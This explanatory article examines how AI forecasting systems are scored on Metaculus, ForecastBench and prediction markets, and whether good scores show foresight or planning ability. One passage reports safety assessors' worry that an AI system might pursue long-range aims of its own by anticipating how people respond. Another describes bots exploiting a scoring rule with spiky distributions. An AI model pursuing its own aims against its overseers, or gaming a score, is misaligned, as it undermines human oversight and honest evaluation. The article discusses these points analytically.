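# Measuring forecasting skill in AI systems from prediction-market and forecasting records

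## How forecasts by AI systems are collected and scored

An AI forecasting system is a program, usually built around a large language model, that assigns a probability to an event before anyone knows the outcome. The events are mostly ordinary, such as an election, next month's petrol price, or whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare it with the probability. A forecasting record is a set of one forecaster's dated probability forecasts, together with the outcomes that later settled them.

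AI systems now have forecasting records that cover thousands of questions. They compete in tournaments, answer questions in ongoing benchmarks and trade with real money on prediction markets, and people cite the results as evidence that these systems can anticipate consequences. The strength of that evidence depends on where the forecasts came from, the scoring rule and exactly what the systems were asked to predict.

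### One question, from wording to score

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public questions, ran a tournament for AI systems. One of the questions was "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" WorldAtlas is a geography website, and President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America that January. Murphy (2026) later ran a forecasting program on the question and published its steps in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*.

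The wording leaves unclear how to treat a website that puts the new name in an article's title but keeps the old one on its map, and Murphy's program did find an updated article title on WorldAtlas. Resolution criteria are meant to close such gaps by naming the exact event, the source that will settle it and the date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question on whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of world banana exports before 2035. The question's criteria add that a single year below 50% between 2018 and 2034 is enough for a Yes, so a forecaster who took the title to mean a lasting decline would be answering a different question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting systems, therefore has the model read the criteria first and warns it that a forecast of the wrong quantity earns nothing.

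A language model on its own has no information about events after its training data ends, so developers add a harness, a program that searches for evidence, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Murphy's harness is a loop of at most ten steps. At each step, the model receives the question and the evidence found so far. It writes down a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the points still unresolved. It then chooses whether to search the web, open a page, fetch a data series or submit a final answer.

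In one run on the WorldAtlas question, the model started at a probability of 50%, which represented no information. After its first search, it noted that attempts at renaming usually fail and lowered the probability to 5%. It raised the probability to 65% on the news that Trump had signed the order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and kept it there through a series of inconclusive searches. Late in the run, the model noted that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand, but it didn't change the probability until the last step, when it submitted 28%. The question resolved No.

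The usual score for such a forecast is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, here (0.28 − 0)² = 0.078, where lower is better. Murphy ran the program five times on the question. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%, which scores 0.325. That is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always scores, but better than the five runs' average score of about 0.36. Averaging more runs also improved accuracy on Murphy's larger set of 400 questions. Because the program's score on the same question could be good or bad depending on the run, one question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. The example was also a backtest, a test on a question already resolved, in which the system is meant to see only what was known earlier. A backtest is weaker evidence of skill than a forecast made while the answer was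 still open.

Someone also has to resolve each question, which takes a lot of work when there are thousands. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that resolved 1,499 questions by itself: 1,058 as No, 436 as Yes and 5 as annulled (withdrawn because no valid answer existed). A human checker judged that 3 questions in a sample of 100 needed annulling, and the system had identified one of them. The system tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. Careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, so benchmarks of this size will probably continue to contain a few wrongly resolved questions.

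### Tournaments, benchmarks and markets

In a tournament, an organiser publishes questions, collects forecasts before a deadline and ranks the entrants. Metaculus held its fifth tournament for AI systems between 7 January and 15 April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after ninety minutes. A little over half were yes-or-no questions, about a third required a number, and the rest required a choice among options. One question was about the average price of regular petrol in the United States in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. On 99 of the questions, Metaculus also collected forecasts from ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their strong records and clear reasoning, and hid their answers so that bots could not copy them.

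Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own. They shared one prompt and differed mainly in their language model, which allows a rough comparison of models with the harness nearly constant. The prompt contains the question, its resolution criteria, a summary of the news and the date. The model must first state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It must then give a probability, with a reminder in the prompt that the world changes slowly most of the time.

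A continuously updated benchmark keeps running, whereas a tournament ends and the next one has new questions and new entrants. In the design published by Karger and colleagues, ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks from nine sources, and developers have 24 hours to submit answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest from public data series using templates, for example whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a future date than on the day of the forecast. Each data question requires forecasts for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. The benchmark can therefore collect long-range forecasts now, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts until a decade after they are made.

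Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the previous day's crowd estimate on the source platform. Karger and colleagues defend this by arguing that crowd estimates move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Before resolution, however, the score rewards agreement with the crowd, so a forecaster who was right when the crowd was wrong gets credit only once the question resolves.

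Prediction markets provide another kind of record. People on these markets trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain ten cents on average by buying at 20 cents, and such purchases push the price up until buyers and sellers balance. A price of 20 cents therefore corresponds to a probability of about 20%, though fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make this estimate less exact.

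Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026, and added a second exchange, Polymarket, in February. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. The main measure was account value, which is cash plus what the open positions would fetch if sold immediately. Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a harder test than accuracy, because buying at 20 cents and being right demonstrates far more skill than buying at 99 cents what everybody already expects.

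A model's trading account balance is an imprecise measure of its forecasting skill. A purchase at 20 cents shows only that the model's probability was above 20%, which could mean 25% or 90%. The balance also depends on bet size, timing and fees. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes models that lose money trading even though their probabilities are about as good as the market's.

### Scoring rules

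A forecast of 28% is neither right nor wrong, so a record needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. For yes/no questions the most common is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

averaged over all the questions in the record. A forecaster who says 80% of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. Murphy reports results on a rescaled version, the Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). There 100 is perfect, constant 50% earns 50, and an average Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80.

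The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Some authors flip the sign, as *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, notes, so lower scores are better in some tables.

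The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event fails to happen, forecasters who gave it 99% and 99.9% receive Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, which are practically the same. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said 100% would score minus infinity. Metaculus prevents infinite losses by keeping yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its *Scores FAQ* notes that if the event does happen, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by only 0.009. For a record that contains rare and drastic events, the choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher.

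Questions about quantities need more than this, because the forecast is a whole range of values with probability spread over it. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, turns such a forecast into a long row of yes/no forecasts, one per threshold: will the petrol price be at or below $4.00, at or below $4.01, and so on. It then adds up the Brier scores. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a value of x or less, and y is the value that came out, then

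CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better again.

Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS takes into account how close a forecast's wrong guesses were to the outcome. Suppose a football match ends with two goals. Ann had put 40% on two goals, 30% on one and 30% on three. Ben had put 40% on two goals, 30% on none and 30% on four. Both earn a logarithmic score of ln 0.4 = −0.92, because both gave 40% to the actual result. The CRPS, summed over the thresholds "no goals", "at most one", "at most two" and so on, is 0.18 for Ann and 0.36 for Ben. Lower is better, and Ann scores lower because her other guesses were closer to two.

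Metaculus scores forecasts of quantities with a version of the logarithmic score, which some bot makers found a way to exploit. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot could raise its score without predicting the answer any better by putting all its probability on the whole numbers and none between them. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage. Bots would have gained very little from this method under the CRPS, because such spikes hardly change the probability below any given threshold.

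### Why these rules reward honesty

The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS are all proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Many rules that look sensible are not proper. One such rule scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does best, averaging −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

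For the Brier score one line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), and (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.17 for saying 90% and about 0.20 for saying 99%.

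This guarantee covers the average score but not the chance of finishing first. An entrant who cares only about winning might do better by exaggerating their forecasts and hoping for a lucky run. Metaculus pays prizes in proportion to the square of an entrant's total score, a scheme it describes as "essentially proper", provided the tournament has enough independent questions. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an honest forecast is accurate.

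### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with the frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is easy to check and developers like to report it, but a forecaster can have it in full and still be useless. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Kevin Murphy of the WorldAtlas example) showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

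Brier score = calibration error − resolving power + base uncertainty

Calibration error and resolving power are computed by first sorting the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all questions. Resolving power is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged in the same way. It measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. (Statisticians call it resolution, a word that forecasting sites use for the settling of a question.) Base uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, and it depends only on the questions.

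Here are three invented forecasters on the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve Yes.

| Forecasts | Events that happen | Calibration error | Resolving power | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% on 50, 10% on 50 | 45 and 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 99% on 50, 1% on 50 | 45 and 5 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.098 |

The forecaster who always says 50% and the one who says 90% or 10% are both perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row is miscalibrated but still much better than the one who always says 50%, because it separates the events just as well as the second forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accordingly describes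 the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible subject to calibration, where "sharp" means concentrated on few outcomes.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable unless someone adjusts them for difficulty, because base uncertainty varies between sets. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, which makes the base uncertainty about 0.22. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus put the share at only 20%, which makes it 0.16. A forecaster who knew only these overall shares would have scored about 0.22 in the 2026 tournament and 0.16 in the 2025 one, despite knowing equally little about the individual questions in both.

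### Scores against other forecasters

Scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. In Murphy's tests, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. One remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions they have all answered. Another is Metaculus's peer score, which takes a forecaster's logarithmic score on a question, subtracts the average of everyone else's, and multiplies by 100. All participants' peer scores on a question add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score but leaves the peer scores roughly unchanged.

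A peer score is meaningful only relative to the other forecasters in the comparison. On the main Metaculus site, the community prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, averages a peer score of 14.8. A bot that scores 14.8 in a tournament of bots has been compared with different forecasters, and Metaculus warns against treating the two scores as equivalent.

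The head-to-head score narrows the field to two. If the question resolves Yes, and the two forecasters had given it probabilities p1 and p2, the score of the first is

100 × ln(p1/p2)

Suppose a bot gives Yes a 60% probability and a human team gives it 75%. If the outcome is Yes, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), which is about −22. If the outcome is No, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 40% and 25%, and the bot scores about +47. The bot gains more points from a No than it loses from a Yes because it gives a higher probability than the team does to No, the less likely outcome under both forecasts. The bot will average about −5 per question if events of this kind happen 75% of the time, and about +5 if they happen 60% of the time.

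An average head-to-head score of −20 means that the first forecaster typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the second assigned it, since e^(−0.2) is 0.82. A score of zero means only that the two did equally well on average. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question also tie at zero, so interpreting a head-to-head score requires some evidence that the opponent is good. A market price can also be used in place of the second forecaster.

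### Forecasts, interventions and plans

These scores all measure how well a system answers one kind of question, but people often want to use them to draw conclusions about other kinds.

The probability that it rains on Saturday afternoon is an ordinary forecast, written P(Y). The probability that it rains given that the neighbour leaves home with an umbrella is a conditional forecast, written P(Y|X). It is higher than the ordinary forecast, because the neighbour has probably looked at the weather report. The probability that it rains if someone hands the neighbour an umbrella is a causal forecast, written P(Y|do(X)), where "do" means that someone intervened to bring about X. It is the same as the ordinary forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

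A plan differs from a forecast because it is a sequence of actions, some of which depend on what happens along the way. A family planning an outdoor meal, for example, picks a date, reserves a hall in case of rain, and looks at the sky on Saturday morning to decide whether to move the food indoors. The family uses forecasts at several points, but no single outcome makes the plan true or false, so there is nothing to compare it with under a scoring rule.

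The example questions in the Metaculus tournaments, such as whether OpenAI would file for a listing by mid-March 2026, call for P(Y), the probability of an event that the forecaster only observes. In ForecastBench's published design, half of each set of 1,000 questions consisted of pairs of events, X and Y. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both happen, that only X does, that only Y does, and that neither does. These answers contain conditional forecasts, because dividing the probability of both events by the probability of X gives P(Y|X). Karger and colleagues give the example of a record high for American shares, which is closely related to whether a recession begins but has little to do with who wins the next football World Cup. Scoring a causal forecast requires someone to carry out the intervention, and nobody in the test brings about the events in these pairs.

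Trading comes closest to planning. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested chose positions, held or sold them over weeks, kept notes and, on Polymarket, could write down plans for later rounds. Each model's stakes were too small to move prices materially, so the market went on much as it would have without its trades.

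## Three views of what a forecasting record shows

People rarely cite a forecasting record for the sake of the questions in it. They use it to support a longer argument, which runs through four claims:

1. The system scored well on a sample of questions.
2. It has forecasting skill, so it would do about as well on new questions.
3. It has foresight about consequences, so it can tell what would follow from an action.
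4. It can plan, which means choosing, carrying out and revising a series of actions towards a distant goal.

Suppose a system has scored well on 300 questions about elections, company filings and petrol prices, and a city is thinking of charging drivers to enter the centre. The city might conclude that the system is a skilled forecaster, that it can estimate how much the charge would reduce traffic, and that it can be trusted to design and run a ten-year transport programme. Each conclusion could be wrong even if the earlier ones were right. The system might have scored well by luck or by copying a betting market. A skilled forecaster might predict that traffic will fall next August, because it falls every August, without knowing how a charge would affect it. And a system that estimated the effect of the charge correctly might still run the programme badly, for example by introducing the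 charge before the extra buses were running.

Uncertainty also compounds with each step. Someone who is 80% confident in each of the three steps after the scores, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 51% confident in the whole argument (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Who wants the conclusion

Many people interested in this argument want advice. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a report in The Straits Times, describes hedge funds as the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. Mantic, one of the startups in the report, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the use of AI forecasts to spread. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he imagines businesses asking how much money a new product would make, political consultants asking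 how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances, and voters asking what the country would look like under each candidate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes researchers who already use AI forecasters to estimate the risk of disasters caused by AI, including the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Most of these users have a decision to make and need to foresee the consequences.

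People who assess the safety of AI systems care about forecasting records partly because they worry that a system might pursue long-range aims of its own. To do that well, it would have to anticipate how people and institutions would respond to its actions, perhaps months or years ahead. If a forecasting record were good evidence of this ability, assessors could easily monitor it on public leaderboards. Even then, the record would not be evidence of whether a system has such aims.

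A customer also has more to fear from overrating a system and acting on bad advice than from underrating it, while the reverse is true for a safety assessor. An assessor might, for example, treat a mediocre tournament result as proof that a system can't plan, when the tournament never tested planning.

Alexander gives another reason for watching the scores that doesn't depend on the four claims. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits everyone and the best people are already close to the limit. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander treats forecasting as a test case, arguing that if AI forecasters go far beyond the best humans, people should worry that AI will do the same in other skills. It would be less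 informative if AI forecasters leveled off near the best humans, because the cause might be the unpredictability of elections, which would reveal little about skills where chance matters less, such as research.

### Real foresight

The optimistic view is that a good record shows real foresight. Its main supporters are Metaculus, the startups that sell AI forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench. They start from the fact that a model can't memorise the answers. A model might do well on an old mathematics exam because its training data contained the solutions, but no training data contains the outcome of a future event, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, FRI's account of its 2025 results. Metaculus (2026) made the same argument when it launched FutureEval, its continuously updated benchmark,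 and added that such a benchmark won't become too easy because the questions can keep getting harder.

If an AI system can't answer forecasting questions from memory, it needs other abilities. Bastani and colleagues list data gathering, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking and combining information, and for this reason they consider forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence.

For example, after some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Alexander asked a system built by the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Five minutes later, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. It explained that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of vaccine research had failed, that trials and approval would leave little time before 2040, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray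 against a mild illness. A system from a rival startup, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is encouraging but only weak evidence of accuracy, because the two AI systems may have relied on similar models and the same articles, and nobody can score the answers until 2040.

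Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, used to doubt that AI could compete with people like him because he thought language models lacked the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. In his newsletter *Telling the Future*, where he discloses that he works with Preseen, he explains why he changed his mind. He now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement only because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. For one tournament question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville still finds that such agents sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

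De Neufville connects forecasting to decisions by observing that whenever people decide something, they implicitly forecast what is likely to happen. He concedes that the probability of a single outcome isn't much help to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how a large number of alternatives compare. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive for this. An AI system can answer as many follow-up questions as the decision-maker asks, and it can give its reasons, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* calls useful for persuading decision-makers.

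The premise about memory is sound for questions that are still open, but it rules out only one shortcut. Someone who always says that tomorrow will be about as warm as today will do fairly well without understanding the weather, and a falling barometer predicts storms without any reasoning. So accurate forecasts don't by themselves prove that the forecaster understands causes. The written reasons are further evidence but not proof, because a model's reasons can fail to match its numbers, as happened late in the WorldAtlas run.

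The supporters of this view also stand to benefit from it. The startups need customers, and FRI and Metaculus run benchmarks that become more important if forecasting scores matter.

### Overstated skill

Other researchers doubt that the scores show as much forecasting skill as people claim. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) separate the difficulty of trusting a score from the difficulty of extrapolating from it. Scores are hard to trust mainly in backtests, where information from after the forecast date can reach the model through search results, training data or even the choice of questions.

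Extrapolation is a problem even when nothing has leaked. Many benchmark questions come from websites that publish human forecasts, so a model that matches the human crowd may have copied its forecasts. The system at the top of a leaderboard may also owe its place to a lucky bet. For example, a large set of questions about government policies might all depend on an election between two equally likely winners, A and B. Each policy has a 90% chance of going ahead if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that A will win says 90% every time, and can expect a score of 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest forecaster's score. But if some systems on the leaderboard gamble on A and others on B, a gambler will almost certainly finish first whoever wins.

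Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current systems behave like this, but overconfidence about one big event has the same effect as deliberate gambling. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

Paleka and colleagues also worry about the choice of questions. Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices and sport, and the forecasting site Manifold has questions like "Will I go to the gym today?" About half of the ForecastBench questions in their count came from a single database of conflict statistics. They found little evidence that forecasting benchmarks with such a lopsided mix of questions measure general forecasting ability. Lopsided tests in other fields can still measure a general ability. For example, ImageNet, a collection of pictures for testing image recognition, includes many dog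 breeds, but models trained on it still learn features that are useful for other pictures.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has other complaints, mostly about the human side of the comparison. The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in mid-2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, and ForecastBench adjusts scores statistically for difficulty to compare the two groups. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time and without teams, although research shows that superforecasters do best in teams. AI developers now know which data sources the questions come from and can prepare for them. The company also points out that some AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard but fell below them within weeks,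 as more questions resolved.

Finally, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that many benchmark questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little in common with the new and poorly documented situations the company's clients ask about. Good Judgment would lose business if those clients decided AI forecasts were just as good. It reports that language models haven't matched its superforecasters in client work, but admits the sample is small. It also uses AI itself, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI.

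Most of these objections apply to particular tests, and better tests can answer some of them. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and promises a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament already had a fresh human baseline, and the best bots still came close to the team of Pro Forecasters. Copying is harder to rule out, because a bot that can search the web can find market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the market price it had received.

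Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that better tests would lower the scores. Some errors lower scores instead of raising them. Bastani and colleagues think their 2025 results probably underestimated language models, which had to answer simple prompts without access to the news. The objections are therefore good reasons to distrust close rankings and claims of parity, but they are far from enough to show that AI systems have no forecasting skill.

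### Real but narrow skill

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of question. The open problems he describes come from conversations with FRI staff, so the institute has contributed to this view as well as to the optimistic one.

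A forecasting record can contain only forecasts that somebody was able to score. Alexander notes that researchers don't want to wait fifty years for a result, nor gamblers for their money. Markets also need an event that everyone can observe, or nobody would know whom to pay. The records therefore consist almost entirely of forecasts about short-range, observable events. Forecasters usually have no influence on these events, whereas a person who acts on a forecast is trying to change what happens. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps.

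FRI tested conditional forecasts about a year before Alexander's essay, and the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The FRI staff Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead someone with a decision to make. For example, a forecaster might correctly say that the American economy will probably be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. But the reason might be that a weak economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then last into 2027. In that case, the forecast is no argument against voting for them.

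The difference between ordinary and causal forecasts is a problem for the claim that every decision contains a forecast. Bastani and colleagues give two examples. Deciding whether to take an umbrella requires only an ordinary forecast of rain. But a company wondering about next quarter's revenue needs a causal forecast if it wants to know whether to raise its prices, because its own decision will change the revenue. A good record on ordinary questions supports the first use much better than the second.

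Skill can also vary between subjects, so a good average score over many subjects may mislead a user who cares about only one. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly for the present, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Some experts instead blame a single large error that affected many related questions at once, and they expect it to even out. Alexander asked whether telling a model to assume fast AI progress would fix the problem. The FRI staff replied that the model then just gives higher numbers on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies.

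One weakness of the narrow view is that people can use it to dismiss any forecast they dislike. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement was spending heavily to bring about. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may well be right about the treaty, but this argument is fair only if people say which questions are out of range before they see the forecasts.

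Some of the companies think the skill extends further than Alexander allows. Cassi, a British startup, wrote a reply to his essay, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. These sales are evidence of demand, not accuracy. In the same post, Alexander discloses that he is more likely to write about companies that give him free access.

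A better reply is that human advisers haven't shown that they can answer these questions well either. A city that doesn't trust an AI system's estimate of what a road charge would do will have to ask someone else, probably a consultant with no forecasting record. The city only needs to choose the better of the two. This reply doesn't help a safety assessor, who wants to know what a system can do, not whether it is better than a consultant.

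### Where the views disagree

| View | Do good scores show forecasting skill? | Does forecasting skill bring foresight about consequences? | Does foresight bring the ability to plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real foresight | Yes | Yes, because every decision contains a forecast | No direct argument |
| Overstated skill | Less than people claim | Little discussion | No direct argument |
| Real but narrow skill | Yes, for short-range events | Unproven | No direct argument |

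Someone can believe that the skill is both overstated and narrow, because these objections concern different steps. They also call for different evidence. A tournament with fresh human experts and hidden forecasts can help show whether AI systems are as skilled as their scores suggest, but even a strong result won't show whether they could predict the effect of a road charge.

The last column is nearly empty because none of these authors argues directly that a good forecaster can plan. When de Neufville and Bastani and colleagues connect forecasts with decisions, they mean decisions by a person who chooses the goal and acts on the advice. They come closest to planning when they discuss what a decision-maker needs to ask. Tournament organisers write the questions for forecasters, but a planner has to work out which outcomes are worth forecasting.

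Mantic and Good Judgment disagree about whether AI systems can formulate their own forecasting questions. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can formulate questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. In trial runs at Good Judgment, AI systems assumed that data existed when it didn't and wrote ambiguous resolution criteria. Each company has a product to sell, and both accounts are anecdotal. Safety assessors need better evidence, because a system pursuing its own aims would have to write its own questions.

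## Whether AI systems match the best human forecasters

In live tests during 2026, the best AI forecasting systems scored about as well as groups of excellent human forecasters. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the bot tournaments on Metaculus, and the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. ForecastBench has the most questions, but its superforecasters last answered any in 2024. The bot tournaments have recent human forecasts, but only on about a hundred questions at a time, and the Cup mainly produces a ranking. Some earlier papers claimed equal accuracy based on backtests, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, doesn't accept backtests as proof.

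### ForecastBench and its 2024 panel

By autumn 2025, ForecastBench was releasing 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half were dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and another whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent. The other half were market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September. The benchmark scores the two types separately and weights them equally in the overall score.

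The human standard is the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Good Judgment understands that about eight of them answered each question, whereas even its most basic projects use at least sixteen, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. But the median of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical member's, and a reader of the October 2025 results by Bastani and colleagues complained that comparing a single model with a crowd's median was unfair. A system that ties with this panel has therefore probably done better than a typical superforecaster working alone, but hasn't necessarily matched a well-organised team.

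In those October results, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and perfect forecasts score zero. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance between the two and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. Copying the prices in its prompt helped GPT-4.5 on market questions. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and extrapolating that trend gave parity with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

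The gap closed a little sooner than that. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 over two systems tied for second place, one from xAI and one from Cassi. In April the superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the nearest AI system, according to Good Judgment. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system had overtaken them on market questions.

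FRI based the overall claim on p-values. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a human lead at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these figures is the probability that the system is as good as the superforecasters. Almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable on a small enough test, so a high p-value is good evidence of parity only if the test could have detected a gap that matters.

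This test compares people with AI systems on few market questions. An early ForecastBench (2025) leaderboard that included both people and language models covered 76 market questions and 422 dataset questions. The two types have equal weight, so one market question affected the overall score between five and six times as much as one dataset question, and a few surprising outcomes could change the order at the top. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, as Dominus notes, and whichever system comes first in such a large field has probably had some luck.

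There are far more dataset questions, but beating superforecasters on them is less impressive. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire a team of superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do this. A bot can usefully look up a long data series and calculate how often it rises over a month, but people were never especially good at that task. FRI partly agrees, and considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgement about events without a close precedent.

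### Scoring answers to different questions

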